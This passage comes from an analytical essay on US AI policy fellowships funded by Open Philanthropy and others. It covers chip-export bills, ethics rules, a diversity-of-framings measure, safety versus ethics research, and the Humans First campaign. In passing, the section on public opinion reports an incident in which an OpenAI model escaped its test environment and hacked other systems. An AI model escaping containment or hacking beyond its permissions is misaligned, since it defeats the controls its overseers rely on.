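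Banks also had plenty of reasons of his own. An article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2025) reproduced calls him one of the leading China hawks in Congress and credits him with several bills against Chinese influence. In March 2026 he told a conference that a "second cold war" was tied to the AI race and that "we can't let China win it", according to his office's *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race* (2026). The bill's central rule fits that explanation, because giving American buyers priority for American chips is a remedy for falling behind in a race. Someone mainly worried about dangerous AI would care at least as much about what those buyers did with the chips.

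A fellow with that worry might still have helped, because many effective altruists support chip controls too. The two groups lobbied on the same side. A dated memo could separate their influence if it showed that the fellow suggested giving Americans first refusal before anyone else in the office did, but nobody has produced one.

### What became of the bill

Banks and Warren submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the Congressional Record (2025) printed it on September 2. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that White House adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans later that month to drop the amendment, again warning that tight controls could let Huawei win the AI race. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and American Compass asked senators to keep it, according to ARI's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act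 in the NDAA*.

The Senate passed it in October as part of the defense bill, Washington Technology reported in *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). On November 6, Banks introduced the same provisions as a separate bill. MeriTalk lists Warren, the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer among its backers. Two weeks later, White House officials were asking Congress to reject the measure, according to Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

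In December, lawmakers left the chip export measure out of the final defense bill. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes China hawks and AI safety advocates opposing Nvidia and other companies over the measure. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips and would have gained priority, supported it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to the Capitol that week.

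The idea survived. Banks says that the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip adopted the core principles of his bill, though as its sponsor he has reason to see his own work in the rule. In April he and Warren introduced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the Senate version's original sponsors. By July the act was in the Senate's next defense bill, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

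In November, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) that Congress had become more likely to restrict chip sales after news that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its own rules, which Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the first policy response to the news. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The measure would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead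 of the H200, for at least 18 months.

Much the same coalition lost in 2025 and was close to winning a year later. The scandal, rather than Banks's former fellow, can explain that change, but it does not explain why a finished bill with sponsors from both parties already existed when the scandal broke. Whoever wrote and defended the earlier version deserves some credit for that, but the known candidates include Banks, Warren, their permanent staff, two advocacy groups and some of the largest companies in the world.

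### What another adviser would have done

The fourth premise is about the placement effect, so it depends on whom the office would otherwise have had. Without Dana, the senator might have had another program's graduate, a 26-year-old generalist, or only lobbyists' memos. In 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an email experiment on state legislators that gives some idea of how much the adviser's message matters.

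Besides the stories and the plain introductions to a think tank, the researchers tested messages that offered expert information with a fact sheet. Each of the three types had two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethical and social effects. Each of the more than 7,300 offices received one of the six messages at random.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, by Schiff and Schiff, reports that expert information raised engagement (clicks and webinar sign-ups or attendance) by 28 percent compared with a plain introduction, and that stories raised it by 34 percent. (Their later summary for a general audience rounds the figure for stories to 30.) If equal numbers of offices had received each version and 100 had responded to the introduction, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The paper treats expert information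 and stories as equally effective. Schiff and Schiff also report that the ethical version did as well as the economic one regardless of party.

This partly helps the critics, because if legislators will attend to either version, whoever chooses the version has some power over what they think about. It also helps the defenders, because a fellow's technical knowledge brought no special advantage. A company with a good story about a small business ruined by regulation could have got the same attention.

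Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, which suggests that newcomers to an issue are easier to reach. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. Congress in 2026 has plenty of staff, but AI is no longer new there, so it's hard to say how the results would carry over. The experiment included no message about catastrophe, so it cannot show how lawmakers respond to the framing that the dispute is mostly about.

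Clicking on a link also doesn't mean agreeing with its content. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. An advocate who measured only attention might have counted those stories as successes.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, studied something closer to a fellow's actual work. He spent a couple of years working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and personally briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and drew four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of colleagues who had not. *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview with Zelizer, presents the result as a reason for optimism about lawmakers.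 *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) treats staff briefings as one of three common sources from which legislators learn what position to take.

An in-house briefing can thus affect what a legislator supports. But Zelizer compared a briefing with no briefing, while the dispute about fellowships is usually about having one adviser rather than another. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices need in-house experts partly so that corporate lobbying does not overpower them. Fellows may make almost no difference if the alternative is a graduate of a similar program, but they probably do make one if the realistic alternative is lobbyists, and many critics of the industry would welcome that.

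### From advice to policy, and the rival causes

Small changes in the last two premises make a large difference to the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Horizon's 80 or so fellows hold the catastrophic-risk framing and half of those have discretion over something it bears on. Suppose a fifth of that group do something that a replacement would not have done, and that this changes a policy in one case out of ten:

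80 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4 policies

On these figures the whole program has probably changed nothing yet. If half of the group act differently and three in ten of them succeed, the answer is three policies:

80 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3 policies

Three policies could matter a great deal if one were a rule on chip exports. Nobody has the data to choose between these estimates, so a critic and a defender could agree on every documented fact and still disagree about which estimate is right.

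The best evidence that the wider network influenced policy comes from RAND, not from fellows. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of a network of policy groups, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. That September he testified to a Senate panel on the dangers of AI, particularly in biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The Examiner quotes Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, telling colleagues that their work had "informed new export controls" and a coming White House action. Matheny was describing his own institution's success, and "informed" could mean many things. Still, there is clearer evidence of influence for RAND's testimony and analysis than for any fellow's memo. Alstott's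 example also shows the limits of access, since Congress did not enact a licensing law.

Lawmakers' own demands are a strong rival explanation. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked to advance the committee's priorities, which it listed as innovation, competitiveness, transparency and fairness. An office that already wants a chip bill will ask for someone who can write one. The office's interest then leads to both the fellow's arrival and the bill, so the fellow arriving first doesn't show that the fellow caused the bill.

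Company lobbying could both block a policy and produce one. Nvidia and the White House stopped the GAIN AI Act in 2025 despite a Senate vote, bipartisan sponsors and whatever help a fellow had given. Microsoft and Amazon wanted the act for commercial reasons. Companies had visible power on both sides, but no one has documented any influence by the fellow.

Public opinion used to be a weaker explanation for AI policy than it is now. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, concluded that the early American agenda on AI was "primarily expert-driven" and that the public played no key role in directing attention to social and ethical questions. That finding supports the idea that experts can set an agenda while few others are paying attention. By 2026 many others were, and Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a poll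 in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

Incidents have probably done more than any staff program to make the danger seem real. In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all the groups. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raised future catastrophes. A speaker in 2021 could not have used the OpenAI example because the incident had not happened yet. The tests measured which message persuades, so they don't show what people believed beforehand.

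These causes can also work together. An incident creates demand for a response, and the people already in the office determine which response is ready. Fellows are more likely to affect which response is ready than to create the demand, so their influence is hard to see in any timeline of public events.

### Restrictions from an administration hostile to effective altruism

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these interventions as licensing in practice. Three months later, officials in the same administration were attacking effective altruism by name.

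In 2023, the ethics researchers Politico quoted worried that people funded by Open Philanthropy would bring about a licensing regime. An executive branch that regarded the movement as an enemy later introduced something like one. This counts against the idea that such a policy requires sympathetic staff, since a government can adopt a remedy associated with the catastrophic-risk framing without liking the framing's proponents or their reasons. Powerful models, security fears and a wish to control American technology may have been enough.

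It does not prove that the network had no influence. Proposals to test and license advanced models had been circulating in Washington for at least three years, partly through researchers whom Open Philanthropy paid. An official who needs a policy tool quickly may adopt an existing proposal without asking who developed it. But that influence would come from ideas spreading through reports and testimony over years, with no special role for fellowships.

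The choice of export controls also suggests that officials were thinking about foreign access at least as much as about loss of control. In September, President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown of AI development. Restricting a model and refusing to slow development both fit the competition framing, in which the aim is to keep the best systems from a rival. If the June restrictions were a victory for the catastrophic-risk framing, the refusal needs another explanation.

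### Outside-paid staff and conflicts of interest

Some critics object to the fellowships whether or not they change policy. Tim Stretton, who follows Congress for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He also thinks they should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Stretton described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest.

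Open Philanthropy is linked to industry through its donors and staff. Dustin Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its program officers sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Levine replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that the board member held no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

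People also disagree about which rules would benefit those companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few firms that could cope with it. Levine said that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies that build them and spare smaller rivals. A rule can cost a large company money and still keep competitors from catching up. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which makes it harder to argue that the donor's program acts for the company.

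American law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in government, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which Politico and the Examiner both cite. Federal agencies chiefly use the Act to borrow staff from universities, state governments and nonprofits, normally for up to two years at a time. Borrowed staff are subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest laws, which mostly concern money. A fellow at the Commerce Department, for example, could not take part in a decision that affected her sponsor's finances. The laws hardly apply when a donor's interest is simply a belief that chip controls will prevent a disaster.

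Under Senate Rule 41, a person on an outside salary who works full time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must also report who pays the person and how much. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give outside-funded fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's own knowledge. If "benefit" means money, most AI fellows easily comply. If it includes progress toward a policy the sponsor wants, as Stretton argues, an AI fellowship with any donor that has views on AI policy could hardly let its fellows work on AI. That reading would also cause problems for the science association whose Senate fellows Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have helped to fund.

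A more practical problem with disclosure is that the report on Dana would name the fellowship that pays her but not the fellowship's funders. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought this suggested an attempt to mask the source of the money. He asked how people would react if a pro-Israel lobbying group used an apparently independent foundation to fund foreign policy experts for congressional offices.

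Horizon has answered that it operates independently of Open Philanthropy, does not direct fellows to particular offices, and refuses money meant to influence specific policies. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon's replies address whether funders control the program or its fellows, but Skaggs was asking what the public can find out. Even a program that leaves its fellows entirely free can owe a senator's constituents the names of its large donors. That part of the objection is sound and would apply equally to a program funded by chip companies. Stretton's proposed ban goes further than the evidence of harm supports and would probably make many offices rely more on lobbyists.

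### How exposing a network can discredit its framing

Most people who hear a claim about AI risk cannot check it, so they consider who is making it. If a reporter shows that one donor funds many of the experts making the claim, listeners may reasonably give less weight to the experts' agreement, because people whose careers depend on the same donor are not fully independent of one another. It would be a mistake to discount the evidence as well, since the donor's identity has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

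According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks went further in November 2025 and blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy is by far the largest. As evidence of the money's effect, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

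The survey cannot support that conclusion. China and the United States differ in far more than the budgets of AI nonprofits, and a single comparison doesn't show that American opinion changed when the grants arrived. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people were worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors did create public distrust, it was apparently not about the risks they wanted to emphasize. Adelstein also objected that the fact that some wealthy people agree a risk is real "isn't an argument against" it.

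The ethics researchers of 2023 and Sacks described much the same network for opposite purposes. Raji wanted Congress to regulate the AI systems already in use and thought the network was distracting Congress from doing so, while Sacks wanted less regulation of any kind. Critics who give a network a bad reputation cannot control who else uses the accusation, and a charge of hidden funding can also damage people who never took the money.

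The administration's campaign in September 2026 was broader still. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the effective altruism movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Under Secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini describe this as an attempt to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The movement was a convenient target for Republicans. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70 percent leaned left, and most were young, white and male.

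Public worry does not seem to have fallen. The poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a risk to humanity came out after the campaign had begun, but it also followed public warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the year's incidents, so it cannot show that the attacks backfired. The attacks may have had more effect inside government, where aides have careers to protect and can easily avoid a suspect phrase. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, observes that early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan and studies the triggers that can make such an issue partisan. A label like "effective altruist" could be one of those triggers, and a fellow with that label may lose influence even with an office that agrees with her.

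A policy can survive this if it can also be justified under another framing. Effective altruists and China hawks both wanted chip controls. In 2025 Bloomberg described the GAIN AI Act's "America first" framing as designed to appeal to the Trump administration, and by 2026 Banks was presenting the act's successor as a way to write the president's restrictions into law.

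## Whether the programs narrow or widen the range of views

AI fellowships could make the people who advise government on AI more alike in their views, even if the programs have never changed a bill. Critics think this is already happening. Defenders reply that the programs bring in a concern that staff in most offices would otherwise never hear. Both could be right at different times, because a program adds variety while its framing is rare but can reduce it once that framing is common.

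### Counting framings

A list of the framings present in a government is a poor guide to how varied its thinking is. If 98 of 100 staff hold one framing and two other framings have a single supporter each, the list has three entries, but only the first will come up in most meetings. The *effective number of framings* accounts for how many people hold each one. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of each framing. In this example it is 1.04, while three framings with equal shares would give 3. Ecologists use the same formula for species, and political scientists use it for parties.

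Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 staff work on AI policy. Sixty hold framing A, 30 hold B and 10 hold C:

1 ÷ (0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10²) = 1 ÷ 0.46 = 2.17

A fellowship that favors C then adds 30 people, of whom 24 hold C, three hold A and three hold B. There are now 130 staff:

1 ÷ [(63/130)² + (33/130)² + (34/130)²] = 2.72

If the fellowship had added 300 people in the same proportions, there would be 400 staff:

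1 ÷ [(90/400)² + (60/400)² + (250/400)²] = 2.16

| Fellows added | Hold A | Hold B | Hold C | Effective number of framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 2.17 |
| 30 | 63 | 33 | 34 | 2.72 |
| 60 | 66 | 36 | 58 | 2.84 |
| 300 | 90 | 60 | 250 | 2.16 |

Variety peaks at about 60 fellows and then falls. With 300 fellows it is back where it started, but C dominates instead of A. The effective number of framings doesn't depend on which framing is in the majority or which is correct, so someone who is sure that C is right may welcome the fall in variety.

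A lopsided cohort can also widen the range more than a balanced one. Thirty fellows divided equally among the three framings would raise the effective number only to 2.45, because many of them would hold framings that were already common. Evidence that a program's fellows mostly think alike is therefore not enough to show that the program narrows the range of views in government, because its effect also depends on what everyone else there thinks.

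Nobody has made such a count for AI fellows or the staff around them. The closest figures are Schiff's counts of three frames in Twitter messages from members of Congress. If each use of a frame counts separately, the effective number of frames is 2.73 out of a possible three. But a count includes only the categories the researcher thought of, and Schiff's did not include catastrophic risk.

Counting staff has other problems. Dana worries mostly about fraud and a little about losing control of AI, but the formula counts her under only one framing. It also gives a committee's staff director the same weight as an intern. Coding what people write would avoid the first problem, because one memo can use two framings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) does something like this for six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, sorting the witnesses by affiliation and grouping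 their testimony into common narratives. A researcher could do the same with office memos if the offices released them.

### Cohorts, programs and single offices

The answer also depends on whether one measures the range of views across offices or within each one. Suppose three senators each have one AI adviser, and each adviser holds a different framing. The effective number of framings is 3 across the group of advisers but 1 within each office. The senators may hear the other views later in committee, but they may have already taken a public position by then.

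A fellow who disagrees with an office's staff widens the range of views there. If five staff all hold A and a fellow who holds C joins them, the effective number of views rises from 1 to 1.38. But fellows and offices choose each other, and this year's TechCongress placements suggest that they often do so based on shared interests. A cohort with many views could therefore end up spread across offices where everyone holds the same view.

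Several programs together can offer a wider range of views than any one of them. If one program produced only people worried about catastrophe and another only people worried about discrimination, an agency that hired from both would hear two framings. Combining programs adds less variety when the same people pass through several of them, as some IAPS fellows have.

Programs usually describe their diversity in terms of party, discipline or background, which are easier to record than framings. The Washington Examiner counted fifteen Horizon fellows in Congress, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. The same formula gives 1.92 effective parties for this group, out of a possible two. Yet all fifteen could have treated AI as a race with China, since members of both parties do.

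Discipline is a somewhat better clue. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, found that those with technical backgrounds rated research on human subjects as less useful and tended to collaborate less across disciplines. A program that admits only engineers may therefore get fellows who trust a benchmark score more than interviews with people harmed by an AI system. Those engineers could still hold any of the four framings.

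### Shared money, reading and contacts

Shared funding is one reason to expect the programs to make views more alike. Transformer's article on the insularity of AI safety reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Transformer, which many people in AI policy read, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

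Dana could read about a bill in a newsletter, call a think tank about it and ask a friend from her fellowship. If all three agreed, she might think she had three independent opinions, even though one donor had helped fund the newsletter, the think tank and the fellowship. A large donor affects which views Dana can easily find by deciding which organizations can afford full-time staff, even if it never tells anyone what to say. Transformer's article, for example, is a long criticism of the field its donor built.

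Shared reading can have the same effect without shared funding, for example if Dana's whole cohort relied on the same three experts. Navaie, summarizing the study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes a safety community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. Such a community can spread a mistake as quickly as a good idea, because the people best placed to notice the mistake learned from the same sources.

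Hiring through contacts adds to this. Alex Altair, a researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was much easier because he would have to check a stranger. The evaluation group METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group linked to effective altruism. The article also describes researchers in Berkeley and San Francisco who live with, date and work with one another. This is not unusual in a small field, and academics do much the same, but it means that an outside applicant has to be noticeably better than an insider to get the same job.

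Effective altruism, the movement behind much of this money, is also fairly uniform. The 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite found that most effective altruists lean left, 68.8 percent are male, 75 percent are white, and their average age is 32.4. These figures describe the movement, not policy fellows, many of whom have no connection to it. Background may still affect which harms seem urgent. A 30-year-old programmer is less likely than a retired factory worker to know somebody whose benefits an algorithm cut off, and so may never think to ask about that harm.

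### The separation of safety from ethics research

If safety researchers and ethics researchers seldom work together, a program that recruits from only one group will probably miss what the other knows. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labeled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, labeled each author by their papers, and linked coauthors.

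Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of the links joined people with the same label. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were assigned at random. This is good evidence that the two groups are separate, though the gap is modest.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the groups are fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the groups, and the top 5 percent lie on 88.1 percent. But shuffling the labels at random gives 52.9 and 86.4 percent, so most of the concentration seems to come from a few prolific researchers who connect almost everyone in AI. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51.0 percent had a mixed label,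 so a typical researcher uses some of the vocabulary of both groups.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a larger and newer study, is more critical of safety research. It used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers (6.0 percent). Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

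Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva deliberately used a narrow definition of safety taken from the companies' own frameworks. Under this definition, most work on social bias counts as ethics. Papers that warned only of catastrophe also did not count as mentioning harm to people. But Silva also checked measures that do not depend on the categories, such as where papers on race appeared. More than half of the papers on race came from three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 percent of all the papers.

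Few of the safety papers in the same study focused on catastrophe. Only 28 of them, or 1.3 percent, dealt mainly with keeping control of AI systems, deception by those systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The largest group, about a third, was about how models work internally. A fellow from safety research has most likely worked on something that people with any of the four framings could use.

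Applying the same formula to Silva's counts gives an effective number of 1.21 for 2020, when there were 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers, and 2.00 for 2025, when there were 1,282 and 1,213. Two is the highest possible value with two categories, so the growth of safety research made this part of the literature more varied. At the general AI conferences, where 60 percent of such papers are now about safety, the effective number has already fallen to 1.92, and it will fall further if safety research keeps growing faster than ethics research.

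The safety and ethics literatures may also be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of their abstracts year by year and found that they had become more similar, mostly because safety papers had come to read more like ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools, which make all abstracts sound alike, could explain some of this.

These studies measure research, so their bearing on policy is less certain. Roytburg and Miller think each community passes an incomplete picture to policymakers. They contrast international reports on AI safety, which they say neglect bias and fairness, with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which does not cover long-term catastrophic risks. An aide who read both would have most of the picture, but one who took a single course from one community might not know that the other's documents existed.

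### Which framings were already there

As the invented example suggests, a program's effect may depend on how common the catastrophic-risk framing already is among the people its fellows join. In American state legislatures it still seems rare. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports from state AI committees with human-computer interaction research. Only 13 percent of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 percent of the research papers. Misinformation appeared in 44 percent of the reports and 46 percent of the papers. A fellow worried about catastrophe would probably bring a new concern to most of those committees. That may have changed since the study came out in July 2026, because the public learned of that summer's most alarming incidents soon afterwards.

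The framing is probably more common in Congress, but its absence from the descriptions of this year's TechCongress placements suggests that it is far from dominant. Irwin (2026) writes in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to President Trump. But among the few hundred people in Washington who work on AI full time, the framing may already be common enough that another like-minded cohort would narrow the range of views. A program could therefore widen the range in Congress as a whole while narrowing it among the specialists Congress asks for advice.

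This does not necessarily push out other concerns, since a framing's share can fall while the number of people who hold it stays the same. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) challenge the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from harms AI causes today. They point out that many people who worry about existential risk also care about present harms, and that their warnings can strengthen the argument for oversight now. This is reasonable for public debate, where one news story can lead to another. It applies less well to Dana's office, which has one technology adviser and a fixed number of hours.

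### Who else would advise

Defenders of the programs can cite evidence that they widen the range of views. Horizon places fellows with both parties, and some of its fellows have argued in public against apocalyptic views of AI. Readers who replied to Transformer's article said it was out of date. One pointed out that BlueDot now advertises on LinkedIn instead of recruiting mainly among effective altruists. Another said Britain's AI Security Institute was drawing in traditional academics through a £15 million grant program, and thought the criticism applied much less to people working on governance. These readers sympathize with the field, but anyone can check the advertisements and the grants.

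Governments have become large funders of safety research since about 2023, so the field now depends less on one donor. This has affected the fellowships less because private donors still pay for most of them.

Some newer programs start from framings other than catastrophic risk. Silva did most of the work on *Whose Safety?* while funded by a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. *Whose Safety?* criticizes the catastrophic-risk framing, arguing that AI safety has drawn political attention away from harms people suffer now.

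New conservative money does not always add a new framing. In November 2025, the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced "Winning the AI Race", a three-year, $10 million initiative to develop a conservative AI strategy. The initiative probably makes AI policy more varied by party, but its framing of AI as a race was already common in Washington.

The strongest argument that the programs widen the range of views is that many offices would otherwise get much of their advice from companies. The Daily Herald reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz launched a $100 million political fund in 2025 to oppose candidates who support AI laws the two men consider burdensome. The money goes into elections rather than briefings, but it gives legislators a reason to listen to the industry's view. A fellow with almost any other framing widens the range for a senator who would otherwise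 hear the innovation framing from one lobbyist after another.

Coefficient Giving's $205 million is about twice the size of that fund, so the defenders can't present their side as a few volunteers facing an industry. Their argument also fails when an office would otherwise have used the same money and position to hire a consumer-protection lawyer.

### Humans First

People who want to spread a framing often present it differently to a new audience. Humans First, a campaign for stronger AI rules, is a good case for examining whether doing so adds a new view to the debate or only repeats an existing one.

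The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall that brought together Joe Allen, an associate of the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known in a left-wing climate movement. A month later the group announced that it had become an organization of "grassroots conservatives". Its new head was Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Humans First had recruited her earlier in the year to help it reach conservatives.

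In May the group sent President Trump a letter, signed by Bannon and about 60 others, asking the government to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) notes that this put the signers at odds with the prevailing view in the White House that light regulation would win the AI race. About three dozen church leaders signed, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

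Some conservatives thought Humans First was deceptive. In the Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the publisher Jordan Schachtel called it a vehicle for effective altruists whose own institutions the right distrusts. He wrote that one can "change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of a real movement. Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined. She also said Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years.

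Entman's four parts of a framing give a fairer test than the group's family tree.

| Part of the framing | Catastrophic-risk framing | Humans First |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Large-scale disaster | Threats to security, children, workers and a "way of life" |
| Cause | Loss of control, or misuse of AI | Technology companies acting without accountability |
| Who is to blame | Often nobody in particular; developers in a race | "Big Tech billionaires" |
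| Remedy | Testing or licensing before release, among others | Testing and approval before release, export controls, visa restrictions |

The first three rows differ a good deal. Kremer told the Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or take their own lives. Those are present harms, though not the ones that AI ethics researchers usually study. In an opinion article for the Washington Times, Kremer (2026) attacked "globalist money" in Washington and called for safeguards that put America first, arguments that effective altruists rarely make.

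The remedies overlap much more. Many people worried about catastrophe had wanted pre-release testing for years. But the group's agenda has since moved. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Nolan and Forlini mention that some effective altruists have advocated open borders, so the visa proposal probably did not come from effective altruists.

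Humans First therefore adds a framing, but its support for testing is only partly independent of the people who first proposed it. A legislator who hears from both Kremer and the Center for AI Safety has heard two arguments, but it would be a mistake to treat them as conclusions the two groups reached separately. If Humans First kept asking for tests after the center had stopped supporting them, the view would clearly have become its own.

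The message also had an audience among conservatives, who were only slightly less concerned about AI than Democrats, according to Transformer. Other groups have noticed this audience. In July, Public First Action, which also wants AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win support among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). In March, the Future of Life Institute announced a set of principles together with conservative, progressive and civil-society groups. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presented these principles as the aims of a "pro-human movement".

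Fellows do the same kind of translation on a small scale. Marcus, the member of Dana's cohort who worries about losing control of AI, might write a memo for a Republican office that mentions only China. A researcher classifying the memo would label its framing as competition and conclude that Marcus had repeated the common view. If his office then asked for an inspection of data centers in friendly countries, which competition with China hardly requires, the researcher would have missed what Marcus added.

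### Funding, readings and selection

Programs could do several things to make widening more likely, and some would help more than others.

Mixed funding keeps a program from depending on one donor's opinion, but it does less to widen the range of framings if the new donors want the same thing. *Expert Survey* (2025) recommends government scholarships for people who study critical areas of AI reliability and security. That would add a funder whose reasons are very different from Moskovitz's, but the students would learn much the same subjects. Government money also comes with the government's view, which in Washington is now mostly about beating China. It might be better for several donors to each support a different program, so that no committee has to agree on what all fellows should learn.

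Assigning readings from opposing sides costs little, and any program could start next month. How a program includes opposing views matters, though. The Manne institute for judges invited liberal economists but gave them uncontroversial subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar failure at AI conferences, "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side states its priorities on its own panel and never has to answer the other. They recommend structured disagreement, such as debates and workshops in which each side tries to find faults in the other's work.

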